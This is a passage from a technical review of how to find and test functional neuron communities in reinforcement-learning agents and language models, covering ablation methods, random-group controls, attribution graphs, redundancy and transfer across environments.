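| | up-down | 21% → 6% | 0.77 → 0.53 |
| Key, strong penalty | up-down | 51% → 2% | 0.94 → 0.35 |
| | left-right | 49% → 3% | 0.94 → 0.39 |
| Key, weak penalty | up-down | 50% → 5% | 0.99 → 0.40 |
| | left-right | 50% → 28% | 0.99 → 0.16 |

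Soligo and colleagues report that disabling a community cut forward and backward moves by 83% in the 3D agent, and up and down moves by 95% in the key agent with a strong connection penalty. They conclude that each community handles movement along one axis. The key agent with a weak penalty fits this less well. Disabling one of its communities cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling another cut left and right moves by only 42%. The second community mattered more than the 42% suggests, because without it only about one in 10,000 of the agent's left and right moves reached the correct key, though it still made such moves fairly often, and the return was the lowest in the table.

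Reversing the signs in a community harmed the 3D agent more than disabling the community. The average return fell by 73%, compared with 36% for disabling (40% according to the published returns). Soligo and colleagues explain that with the signs reversed, the agent moves the wrong way instead of avoiding the axis. But the key agent with a weak penalty did better when communities were reversed (returns of 0.57 and 0.49) than when the same communities were disabled (0.40 and 0.16).

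They also compared how often up and down moves ended an episode in success and in failure. For the key agent with a strong penalty, the ratio of successes to failures was 37:1 before any damage, 9:1 with the up-down community disabled and 1:103 with its signs reversed. The reversed agent probably failed by running out of time, not by going to the wrong key. Episodes end after 100 steps, and the published returns are consistent only if a timeout counts as a failure. The reversed agent failed on about 1% of its up and down moves, as expected from an agent that pushes against a wall until the episode ends.

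### Shares of moves and whole episodes

The outcome rates also give the average length of an episode, which affects how to interpret the other percentages. The key agent with a strong penalty took about 2.6 steps per episode when intact and about 54 with its up-down community disabled. Its up and down moves barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.30 per episode, while its left and right moves rose from 1.3 to 53. So nearly all of the 95% fall in the share of up and down moves comes from the extra left and right moves.

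The community still matters, since the agent took 54 steps on a task that had taken it fewer than three. But the 95% figure doesn't measure how often the agent fails to move up or down when it needs to. To measure that, a researcher could run both versions of the network on the states that the intact agent visits and count how often their choices differ, so that a changed choice wouldn't affect which state comes next.

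Episode length also matters for safety. In the obstacle tasks, Soligo and colleagues observed that disabling a module didn't raise the share of moves that ended in failure, which they take to show that the remaining modules can still make good decisions. But when the 3D agent's forward-backward community was disabled, its average episode grew from 2.6 to 25 steps, and the share of episodes without success rose from 23% to 60%. With an average of 25 steps, at most a quarter of the episodes can have reached the limit of 100, so at least 35% must have ended in a collision, compared with at most 23% for the intact agent. The same lower bound of 35% holds for the other two communities, so switching off any one of this agent's modules as a precaution would cause more crashes.

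### What the experiment lacks

Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a random group of neurons as a control. Comparing one community with another is a partial substitute, but a weak one in the key task, where the agent moves along only two axes and a smaller share of moves along one means a larger share along the other. The 3D agent allows a better comparison, but its results are less clear-cut. Disabling its up-down community also cut left and right moves from 43% to 23% of the total, while forward and backward moves rose from 36% to 71%.

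A second problem is that the communities contain output nodes. The up-down community includes the scores for "up" and "down" and the weights that lead into them. Setting those weights to −50 will tend to lower both scores, whatever the hidden neurons do. A good control would keep the same two outputs and replace the community's hidden neurons with random ones from the same layers. If the agent stopped moving up and down then too, the experiment would show only that the community contains those two outputs.

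The early ablation study by Meyes and colleagues shows how much the effect of disabling an arbitrary group of neurons can vary. Besides the agent that swings up a pole on a cart, they trained one to swing up a pendulum and one to keep a pole balanced. They set a window of 120 of the 400 neurons in each agent's first hidden layer to zero, then moved the window 10 neurons at a time through 29 positions. Most positions harmed the two swing-up agents, although a few made no difference or even raised the return. No position affected the balancing agent, which usually tolerated losing half the layer.

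In the second layer, even small ablations harmed the performance of the two agents with a cart, while the pendulum agent performed almost as well without a third of the neurons. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing something up and the second how to control the cart. This is a guess, because it compares separately trained networks, whose corresponding layers may do different jobs. To interpret a 30% fall in return, we need to know how much the return falls when we ablate each of 30 or so other groups of the same size.

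### A fair test

A functional label should come with predictions that could turn out wrong. Take the earlier example of a community with 14 of the grid agent's 64 hidden neurons. If we think it handles vertical movement, we should expect the following:

1. If we disable the community, the agent no longer goes up when the goal is directly above it.
2. It still goes right when the goal is directly to the right.
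3. Random groups of 14 neurons, with the same number from each layer, do less damage to vertical movement.
4. If we keep the community and disable the other 50 hidden neurons, the agent still goes up and down correctly.

The first prediction is about necessity and the fourth is about sufficiency. A group can meet either condition without the other. If the network contains two complete copies of the vertical calculation, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. If one neuron supplies a constant that every later neuron relies on, it is necessary for vertical movement but can't produce that movement alone.

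The number of random groups limits how strong the evidence can be. If a community matters no more than a random group, the chance that disabling it does more damage than disabling any of k random groups is 1/(k + 1), which is 17% for 5 groups, 5% for 19 and 0.1% for 999. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares parts of a small language model with 1,000 random draws and another 1,000 matched by layer. It also chooses the parts on one set of inputs and measures their effect on another, so that parts that look important by chance on the first set gain no advantage on the second. A small policy network runs so fast that a researcher could easily do the same for an agent.

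Matching random groups to a community by size and layer may not be enough. Random groups can contain many silent neurons, which communities usually leave out, and disabling silent neurons does nothing. Almost any group of active neurons would then look important by comparison, so the random groups should also have about the same level of activity as the community.

Some studies identify communities without disabling them. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), for example, finds groups of spiking neurons that are more correlated than a shuffled baseline, but leaves interventions on them to later work.

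### What to put in place of an activation

Disabling a neuron means replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs. Counterfactual ablation, also called resample ablation, uses the neuron's activation on a different input.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, with an average of 10. The next neuron adds −8 to it and applies a ReLU, so it outputs between 1 and 3. Zero ablation changes the next neuron's sum to −8, so it outputs 0. Mean ablation fixes its output at 2, which is in its normal range but no longer carries information about the state. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zero ablation removes both an activation's average and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

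*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value that there is no reason to expect to be neutral. In an agent with ReLU neurons, zero can have a definite meaning. If a neuron outputs how far the goal is to the right, setting it to 0 has the same effect on later layers as a goal that isn't to the right. Setting neurons to their averages can also create combinations that never occur in the grid, such as a "goal to the left" neuron and a "goal to the right" neuron both being active.

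Counterfactual ablation is the most informative of the three for an agent, because it allows a more specific prediction. If the goal is two squares up, for example, researchers can give the supposed vertical community the activations it would have if the goal were two squares down. The agent should then go down, and its scores for "left" and "right" should hardly change. Mini and colleagues did much the same when they replaced the maze agent's activations with those it would have if the cheese were in another place.

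Setting weights to −50 differs from all of these. When the goal is two squares to the left, a first-layer neuron with a weight of −50 on the horizontal distance receives a contribution of 100, which is probably far outside anything that occurred in training. Soligo and colleagues call their experiment preliminary, and expect that changing activations will work better than changing parameters in complex agents, where later layers need inputs in their normal range.

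*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, using 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, the researchers estimated which 0.1% of the neurons mattered most, then disabled those neurons while the model did a different task. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, first for other tasks in the same domain and then for tasks in other domains.

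| Domain of the disabled neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

With every method, the neurons matter mostly for their own domain, but the measured size of the effect varies by up to a factor of eight. Counterfactual ablation has the largest effect because it supplies information that points to the wrong answer. So a community can usefully be compared with random groups under the same method, but there is little point in comparing effect sizes from studies that used different methods.

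Han and colleagues selected these neurons by importance rather than by clustering, so their results provide little evidence about community detection. But researchers could run the same test on an agent with several tasks, such as the taxi. They could disable the neurons that matter most for reaching the first passenger, then check whether the taxi can still reach the second passenger and whether it can still find a destination.

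### Communities of attention heads

Two studies from 2026 tested communities more strictly than Soligo and colleagues did, though in language models and not in agents.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information from earlier words to later ones. The procedure was:

1. Run the model on 2,000 texts. For each text, record how strongly each head focuses on a single earlier position.
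2. Turn each record into on or off, depending on whether it is above or below that head's median.
3. Fit an Ising model to these on-off states and use its couplings as edge weights.
4. Find communities by spectral clustering and select one of them.
5. Disable it by zero ablation, and compare the damage with that from five random groups of the same size.

Xu uses logistic regression to predict whether a head is on from the states of all the other heads at once, and takes the coefficient for each other head as the Ising coupling. Unlike an ordinary correlation, but like a partial correlation, the coupling should be near zero when two heads are on together only because both follow a third. This didn't clearly help here. In the two models without separate experts, edges based on mutual information (how much knowing one head's state reduces uncertainty about another's) matched known types of heads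 about twice as well as edges based on Ising couplings.

The table shows how disabling each community changed the loss. A higher loss means the model is worse at predicting the next word. The first two models are dense, meaning they use all their weights on every input. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through a small number of its subnetworks.

| Model and texts | Heads disabled | Change in loss | Change for random groups (mean ± SD) |
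|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |

All four communities in the dense models passed, and disabling each one did more damage than disabling any of its five random groups. One such result is weak evidence, since an ordinary group would come first one time in six. Four are much better evidence, because if the tests were independent, that would happen by chance about once in 1,300 attempts.

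One reason for caution is that Xu used existing labels for the heads to choose the number of clusters and which community to test, so clustering alone didn't find these groups. Another is that the controls for the natural texts appear to be random groups from the whole model, while the communities lay in its first few layers. Disabling the communities may have had a larger effect simply because early heads matter more. The tests on artificial texts avoid this problem because their controls came from the same layers as the community. The most impressive result, in which OLMo's loss rose 36 standard deviations above the controls, is one of the two without matched layers, and Xu attributes that number partly to how little the five controls varied.

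In the mixture-of-experts model, clustering all the natural texts together found nothing that resembled the known types of heads. Xu then split the texts into four sets according to which experts the model used, and repeated the analysis on each. In one set of 637 texts, the communities matched the labels with an adjusted Rand index of 0.19. This was 3.05 standard deviations above the null model, ten random splits of the texts that averaged 0.085. But removing the selected community lowered the loss on those texts, and lowered it even more on the others.

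A community can therefore be statistically solid even if the network performs better without it. The 3.05 standard deviations measure only how well the clusters match labels based on where the heads focus, not what the heads contribute.

How damage is measured matters for agents. Xu prefers to use the score the model gives the correct next word. Disabling the community in Pythia lowered this score by 3.00 on natural text but raised the loss by only 0.05, which Xu takes as a sign that later layers partly make up for the missing heads. A simpler explanation is that the scores for the other words fell too. The model turns its scores into probabilities, and lowering every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since the correct word's probability barely changed, the scores for the alternatives must have fallen by nearly as much overall. Disabling the community did reduce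 accuracy from 28% to 21%, but most of the drop in the score had no effect on the model's predictions.

The same reasoning settles an ambiguity about the mixture-of-experts model. The score for the correct word fell there too, by 1.52 on the 637 texts, which would count as damage in the dense models. But the loss improved, so the scores for the alternatives must have fallen even more, and the community did fail the test. In an agent, the relevant measure is likewise the difference between action scores.

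Xu also tested heads at earlier stages of training, and the results show that what a unit responds to and what it contributes can develop at different times. In Pythia, the heads that focus on the previous word already did so sharply after a billion tokens of training, but disabling them at that stage did no damage. In OLMo, the heads that later focus on the start of the text did not yet do so after two billion tokens, but disabling them already lowered accuracy far more than disabling random heads did.

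### Communities built from attributions

A co-activation graph can't distinguish neurons that affect the output from neurons that merely follow the input. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, address this by changing what an edge means. They give each neuron an attribution score for each prompt:

|h × ∂ log p/∂h|

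Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's preferred next word. The score estimates how much log p would change if the neuron's activation went to zero. Two neurons share an edge if they rank among the five highest-scoring neurons in their layers on the same prompts clearly more often than their individual frequencies would predict.

Shilov and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B with 10 million prompts. They found communities with the Leiden algorithm and the Constant Potts Model at six resolutions, set aside 17 neurons that were influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They then ran three tests on new prompts. In each, they used zero ablation and measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same.

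- **Necessity:** disabling the community moves the predictions by at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** disabling everything else in the same layers, apart from the set-aside neurons, moves them by at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** disabling everything in those layers apart from the set-aside neurons moves them by at least 0.7.

The third test is easy to forget. If a layer hardly matters for a prompt, any group of neurons in it will seem sufficient.

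One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons did almost nothing. Removing all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four of the set-aside neurons gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here, because the model's other layers and all its attention heads kept working. Removing all the neurons in the six layers except the four set-aside ones also gave a median of 3.15, less damage than removing the six alone caused. The other neurons in those layers may make words that don't fit after "an" more likely, with the six counteracting them.

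Of the new prompts, 10.3% had at least one layer in which a community passed all three tests, 8.7% had at least four such layers, and 3.3% had at least twelve. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled groups still passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real communities. This is a demanding control because the shuffled groups consist of the same influential neurons. The 2.9% pass rate also means that a group of influential neurons can sometimes pass without being a meaningful unit.

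The same experiment suggests that methods based on activations work poorly. When Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by the size of their activations, without using gradients, the resulting communities passed the test on only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, no better than the shuffled groups. Co-activation graphs use correlations rather than the size of activations, so this result doesn't test them directly. But it fits the finding by Lange and colleagues that neurons with similar inputs often have different effects.

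Computing attributions for an agent would take little compute, with p as the probability of the chosen action. A neuron that raises all the action scores equally doesn't change that probability, so its attribution is zero and it gets no edges. For a Q-network, the gap between the highest and second-highest action scores could replace log p. However, two neurons that both push the agent right, one because the goal is there and the other because an obstacle is on the left, will share an edge only if they tend to matter in the same states.

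### Backup copies and passengers

Disabling neurons one at a time can miss a real module if its neurons are redundant. In the six-neuron community that handles "an", one neuron preserves most of the effect by itself. When everything else in the six layers is disabled, that neuron keeps the divergence at 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six neurons are gone. Yet removing any one of the six from the full community changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. Another of their communities, which copies names from earlier in a text, lacks this redundancy and fails when it loses one particular neuron.

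Suppose two neurons in the grid agent's last hidden layer each add 2 to the score for "right", and the other three actions have a score of 1. The agent can either take the action with the highest score or choose at random according to the actor's probabilities:

| Neurons disabled | Score for "right" | Highest-scoring action | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | right | 87% |
| one | 2 | right | 48% |
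| both | 0 | any other | 11% |

A researcher who looked only at the highest-scoring action would conclude that neither neuron matters, but the damage from the first removal is visible in the action probabilities. Whole communities can compensate for each other in the same way, so it is worth disabling them in pairs too, especially since ten communities form only 45 pairs.

Later layers can also partly restore the behaviour after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that this can make a component look less important than it is. It treats zero, mean and counterfactual ablation as different doses of one intervention and varies the dose deliberately. For an agent, one could scale down a community's activations in steps and measure the action probabilities at each step. A policy network with two hidden layers has few later layers that could compensate,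 so duplicate neurons are probably a greater concern there.

Shared inputs can cause the opposite error by grouping neurons that have no common function. If one or two of them matter a great deal, disabling the whole community will have a large effect, which will be wrongly attributed to the rest as well. For example, a taxi community of 14 neurons might all respond to whether the passenger is on board. Disabling it might disrupt every part of the task and suggest a "passenger module", even if 12 of the neurons contribute nothing. Disabling subsets of the community can show which neurons matter. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of their six neurons, and testing all 16,384 subsets of a group of 14 would still be manageable for a small agent.

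Testing an agent is more complicated than testing next-word prediction, because each action changes what the agent sees next. One wrong action can take it into states it never met in training, where even its undamaged neurons may respond badly. A test on a fixed list of states shows the immediate effect of disabling a community, while a test over whole episodes shows the later consequences. In a small environment, a researcher could calculate those consequences exactly with a model checker, as Gross and Spieker did after removing the taxi's inputs. A researcher could also disable a community for a single step and then restore it. If the agent recovers but fails when the community stays disabled, the harm comes from repeated errors rather than a single one.

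## Carrying the analysis to other environments and larger agents

A community that passes every test in one environment may do a different job in another, or no job at all. After trying their method on the cleaning robot, Gross and Spieker conclude that it is "similarly applicable to other environments". A claim like this could mean any of three things:

- The procedure runs in the new environment and produces a graph, communities and a modularity score.
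- The procedure finds the same kind of module there, such as one module per axis of movement.
- When one trained agent moves to the new environment, the same neurons keep the same role.

The first is a low bar, because Louvain returns communities for almost any graph, including one with no real groups.

### What the existing studies support

The procedure runs in different environments. Gross and Spieker applied their version to the taxi and the cleaning robot, and Soligo and colleagues applied theirs to three MiniGrid tasks and Pong. Pong required some retuning. Soligo and colleagues kept the MiniGrid settings for distance and swapping, but halved the layer width, trained for about three times as long and searched again for a suitable penalty.

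Only the MiniGrid results support the claim that the same kind of module appears across environments. Separately trained networks formed one module per axis on flat and 3D grids, but these tasks are similar, with the same kind of input (coordinates relative to the agent) and nearly the same moves. Even so, some networks in the key task left one of the four moves disconnected. The score for that move was constant, so the agent took it whenever the other three scores were low enough. The algorithm still found a horizontal and a vertical module among the three connected moves. The single module in Pong fits the pattern of one module per axis, but it can't show that the method separates modules.

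The taxi and cleaning robot experiments provide almost no evidence on whether findings carry over from one environment to another. The community overlaps of 93% to 97% compare two sets of states within the same environment. The only finding shared by both environments is that the second hidden layer ranked highest on average. If each network has four hidden layers, two unrelated rankings would agree on the top layer a quarter of the time.

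Neither study tests whether neurons keep their roles when an agent moves to a new environment. This is the most important question for safety, because a developer who has checked a module in a simulator needs to know whether the result still holds where the agent will be used.

### A test with one agent and two environments

The test needs two environments with the same inputs and actions. For the grid agent, the second environment could have balls that move towards the agent instead of moving at random. A researcher could proceed as follows:

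1. Train the agent in the first environment and freeze its weights.
2. Record equally many states in each environment, taking a few from each of many episodes. Split each recording into two halves, with no episode in both.
3. Build a graph from each half in the same way. Keep only the neurons that vary in all four halves.
4. Run the Leiden algorithm 100 times on each graph and combine the runs into a consensus partition.
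5. Compute the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two halves of each environment, and between halves from different environments.
6. Repeat the comparison after shuffling each neuron's activations across the states of the second environment. Then repeat it with an untrained network that receives the same states.

The ARI between halves of the same environment shows how much agreement is possible given the noise. The shuffled version should score about 0, and a higher score would mean that something other than co-activation, such as neurons that are almost always silent, is producing agreement. The untrained network shows how much agreement comes from the inputs and the architecture. With made-up numbers, the results could look like this:

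| ARI within an environment | ARI between environments | Same, untrained network | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 | the learned communities carry over |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | the communities depend on the environment |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | the agreement may owe nothing to training |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | the communities are too unstable to compare |

The ARI between environments can be low even if no neuron has changed its role. With frozen weights, a neuron in an ordinary feed-forward network computes the same function of the input in every environment, but which inputs occur together changes. If the goal is always in the opposite corner, for example, the horizontal and vertical communities may merge even though the network still uses them separately.

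The last step is therefore an ablation, in which the researcher disables the first environment's community in the second environment and compares the damage with that from disabling matched random groups. If the agent loses its vertical movement in both environments and the random groups do much less harm, the community has kept its role.

The closest existing evidence comes from Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Norton trained three agents on the Atari game Breakout and then ran them in a version that repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Each agent's set of active neurons stayed nearly the same, changing by at most four neurons, but the agents' scores fell by 41% to 93%. A neuron counted as active if its average activation was above 0.01, and staying active in this sense is a much weaker condition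 than keeping the same role. The result is still a useful warning that an agent's internal groups could look stable in an environment where it no longer plays well.

### Comparing separately trained networks

Comparing two networks is harder because the ARI requires both partitions to cover the same nodes, and neuron 2 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 2 in another.

Suppose a network has six hidden neurons in two communities, one containing neurons 1, 2 and 3 and the other containing neurons 4, 5 and 6. A copy in which neurons 2 and 4 swap positions, along with all their weights, behaves identically, but its communities are now 1, 3 and 4, and 2, 5 and 6. The ARI between the two partitions is −0.11, which looks like no agreement.

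Fixing this requires matching the neurons first. One way is to feed the same states to both networks, correlate every neuron in a layer of one with every neuron in the same layer of the other, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The ARI then compares the communities of matched neurons.

Matching neurons by their activations makes the comparison partly circular. If two neurons in one network behave like their partners in the other, the correlation between the two neurons must match the correlation between their partners, so a near-perfect match guarantees similar graphs. It is therefore important to report how good the match is, compare it with the match between untrained networks, and compute the ARI on states not used for the matching. A good match may also not exist, because one network could use a single neuron for something that the other spreads over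 three.

This method can't be used for the taxi and the cleaning robot because their inputs have different meanings, so no state is a meaningful input to both networks. A researcher could only match communities by what they do, for instance by which inputs each community depends on and which actions get worse when it is disabled. Soligo and colleagues do this informally when they identify a left-right module in several networks.

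### From coordinates to pixels

The agents so far have been small, with inputs that a person can name. An agent that plays from the screen is larger, and its inputs are pixels with no individual names. Norton's agents use a standard network for Atari games, which receives four greyscale frames of 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The network has three convolutional layers, then two fully connected layers of 64 neurons.

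| Layer | Activations | Nodes if each channel becomes one average |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 12,800 | 32 |
| Second convolutional | 5,184 | 64 |
| Third convolutional | 3,136 | 64 |
| Both fully connected | 128 | 128 |
| Total | 21,248 | 288 |

The full graph would have about 226 million pairs of nodes, and the averaged graph would have 41,328. Averaging makes the analysis easy to run but loses information about location, as with the image classifiers.

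The input nodes also lose their meaning. In the taxi's graph, a person can check what a high rank for "fuel" implies. In a game, the pixel in row 30 and column 50 may show the ball in one frame and empty background in the next, so ranking pixels across thousands of frames explains very little. The output nodes keep their meaning, so a researcher has labels at only one end of the network.

A maze agent from 2026 shows what averaged channels can reveal and what they can miss. Researchers following up the cheese-maze study by Mini and colleagues trained it on Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects up to three keys (blue, green, then red), opens the matching locks and then reaches a gem. They recorded the same walk through a simple maze four times, each time with a different one of these objects at the end.

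The cheese agent had channels that tracked its target, but this agent mostly lacked separate channels for each key in its later convolutional layers. The same channels responded to all four objects, and their averages rose and fell together over time, with mean correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers tested. The main difference was the level of activation. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent's usual first target changed from the blue key (93% of runs) to the green one (94%). Sparse autoencoders trained on two of the layers didn't learn separate features for the targets either.

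A co-activation graph of those layers would therefore be unlikely to contain a "blue key" community. It could easily contain a misleading community, because the average activation of many channels jumped whenever the agent collected something. Those channels would correlate because they all change as the game progresses.

But one group of channels in the agent did have a function. Setting 13 of the 32 channels in a layer to zero in one region of the maze reliably kept the agent out of that region, whichever object was there. The researchers found the 13 by removing channels from a larger set one at a time, not by clustering, so we don't know whether they would form a community. The first layer also had channels that detected particular keys. Both results come from one small network in one game, but they suggest that an agent can have modules that don't match the categories a person would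 look for.

### Memory, continuous actions and large state spaces

Gross and Spieker's method doesn't cover agents with memory, in which the same screen can produce different activations depending on what happened earlier. For such agents, each row of the activation table would have to represent both a state and a history, and a model checker would have to track both, which can vastly increase the number of states.

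Many agents with memory are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens, such as words or pieces of an observation. *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models* (Weil, Horta and colleagues, 2025) builds co-activation graphs for two transformer text classifiers, a custom model and the pretrained BERT. Each node is a hidden unit in an encoder layer. As with the image classifiers, related classes formed clusters, and the networks confused similar classes more often. The earlier objection also applies here, since resemblance between classes could explain both results.

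Weil and colleagues showed that the graphs can be built for transformers. To build them for a transformer agent, a researcher must also choose which activations to record, because each hidden unit has a separate one for every token. Averaging over the tokens mixes what the agent sees now with what it remembers. Recording activations at the token where the network chooses its action seems better, because the network has to combine the information there.

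Continuous actions complicate the graph less than the tests used with it. A robot's network might output a force for each joint instead of a score for each move. These outputs can still be nodes, but the sign of a correlation shows whether a neuron is associated with pushing or pulling, so taking absolute values would discard useful information. The gap between the highest and lowest Q-value, which Gross and Spieker use to find critical states, has no direct equivalent if the network doesn't score a fixed list of actions. Researchers also can't count how often a damaged agent moves left, so they would have to measure how far each output shifts.

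When the state space is too large for a model checker, Gross and Spieker suggest running the policy, recording the states it visits and labelling them with a measure such as criticality. This works in any simulator but no longer guarantees that no state is missing. If a dangerous situation arises in one episode out of 10,000, a recording of 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of missing it. Even if it does appear, a few states among so many will hardly affect any correlation.

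Soligo and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes for their small networks, and the recordings filled the memory of a 24 GB graphics card. For larger agents, they suggest processing regions of the network separately. This leaves out correlations between regions, so it is safe only if the modules are already known to be local. A better solution is to keep running totals of each activation, its square and its product with every other activation. Pearson correlations can be computed from these totals, which take up the same space however many episodes the agent plays.

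Clustering could also become slow in larger networks. In these small networks, Louvain's running time seemed to grow in proportion to the number of edges. If a correlation graph keeps every edge, multiplying the number of neurons by ten multiplies the number of edges by about a hundred.

### How many neurons an agent uses

A larger network doesn't necessarily use all its neurons. Norton compared ordinary Atari agents with agents whose convolutional layers kept their random initial weights, so only the later layers learned. The table shows how many of the 64 neurons in the first fully connected layer were active. "Repeated actions" means the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action.

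| Game | Random vision layers | Trained vision layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1–3 | 58–64 |
| Pong, repeated actions | 5–11 | 63–64 |
| Freeway | 2–5 | 49–64 |
| Breakout | 17–26 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders | 42 | 61 |

Norton argues that the number of communities in the agents with random vision layers follows the complexity of the game. Widening the layer from 32 to 128 neurons in Pong didn't clearly change the number, which supports this. Freeway is an exception because an agent that always presses "up" gets about 65% of the best possible score without looking at the screen.

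Norton also reports that silencing the active neurons reduced the Pong agents to random play. The remaining neurons output almost nothing, so silencing the active ones shuts down the whole layer, which would make nearly any agent fail. The test does show that some Freeway agents weren't using the layer at all, but finding out what the active neurons do would require silencing only some of them.

With only three active neurons, a researcher can study each one directly and has no need for communities. But these agents are unusual, and the ordinary ones in the right-hand column present the opposite problem. Nearly all their neurons are active, and many may be redundant. Norton measures this with the participation ratio,

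PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the strength of one independent pattern of joint variation. Ten equally strong patterns give a ratio of 10, and a single dominant pattern gives a ratio near 1. In an ordinary Breakout agent with 51 active neurons in the first fully connected layer, the ratio in the next layer was only 3.6. In the Breakout agents with random vision layers it was between about 10 and 17, although they had far fewer active neurons.

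This could make communities easier to find in ordinary agents, since neurons that follow the same few patterns correlate strongly. But these communities may consist of neurons that are near-copies of each other, like those Lange and colleagues found in classifiers trained with dropout. The comparison uses only one ordinary Breakout agent, so the exact ratio may not be typical.

### When the policy determines what neurons share

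An agent chooses its own training data, which affects how its network stores information. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show how this can lock in a bad policy. Their simplest example has three features and a network with room for only two directions at right angles. The agent chooses between two branches. On the safe branch, it has to handle features 1 and 3 together, or 2 and 3 together. On the other, the pairs are 1 and 3, or 1 and 2.

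If the agent always takes the safe branch, it never sees features 1 and 2 together. The network then makes best use of its limited space by giving both features the same direction and reserving the other direction for feature 3. With suitable rewards, the safe branch has a return of 0. If the agent tries the other branch, features 1 and 2 interfere and the return is −0.5, so it goes back to the safe branch. Had the network adapted to the other branch, features 2 and 3 would share a direction and the return there would be 0.5.

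Shi and colleagues studied co-activation between features, not neurons. To isolate its effect, they built two datasets in which every feature appeared equally often, with the same values, but in different combinations. The networks fitted to these datasets ranked the two branches in opposite orders. The effect also appeared in networks trained with PPO. Of 100 runs that started out preferring the safe branch, only 4 ended up preferring the better one, while all 100 runs that started out preferring the better branch kept that preference. When the networks had much more room for features, every run ended up preferring the better branch.

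This makes it harder to carry communities from one environment to another. A neuron may appear to serve one function only because the agent avoids situations where two of the neuron's features occur together. If the agent can't avoid those situations in the new environment, the neuron will carry a mixture. A co-activation graph built from the agent's own episodes can't reveal the problem, because those episodes lack the states that would expose it. Researchers should therefore also record what happens after actions the agent rarely takes.

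It is less clear how often such traps occur in practice. In MiniGrid's DoorKey task, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, Shi and colleagues let some agents start training episodes from later stages of the task. Success and return improved in 11 of 12 comparisons. But they also improved in five of the six comparisons where the layers that process the observation were frozen, so the later layers may have benefited from more varied training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains on public tasks don't establish superposition as the cause.

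### Features as nodes

If neurons mix several features, a researcher could build the graph from features instead. A sparse autoencoder tries to extract them from a layer's activations x in two steps. An encoder turns x into a long list of numbers, α₁, α₂ and so on, none of them negative and most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

where b is a constant vector and each uᵢ is a learned direction of length 1. One common form of training minimises

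‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once.

The earlier pair of neurons, A and B, output the sum and the difference of the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. Grouping neurons can't separate the two axes, but a sparse autoencoder could, using one direction each for right, left, up and down. If the goal is two squares to the right and one up, A is 3 and B is 1. The "right" feature contributes 2 to both neurons, the "up" feature contributes 1 to A and −1 to B, and the other two features are zero. Training isn't guaranteed to find these directions. The method suits features that are usually absent, but in a small grid the goal is to one side of the agent most of the time.

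To build a graph, the researcher would replace the columns for neurons with columns for features and continue as before. Correlation works less well here because each feature is zero in most states. Suppose two features are each active in 1% of states, always at the same strength, and never together. Their correlation is only −0.01, almost the same as for two unrelated features. A count of how often two features are active together, compared with the count expected by chance, would be easier to interpret. If each layer has its own autoencoder, one piece of information can also appear as a feature in every layer, so a community may consist of copies of the same feature.

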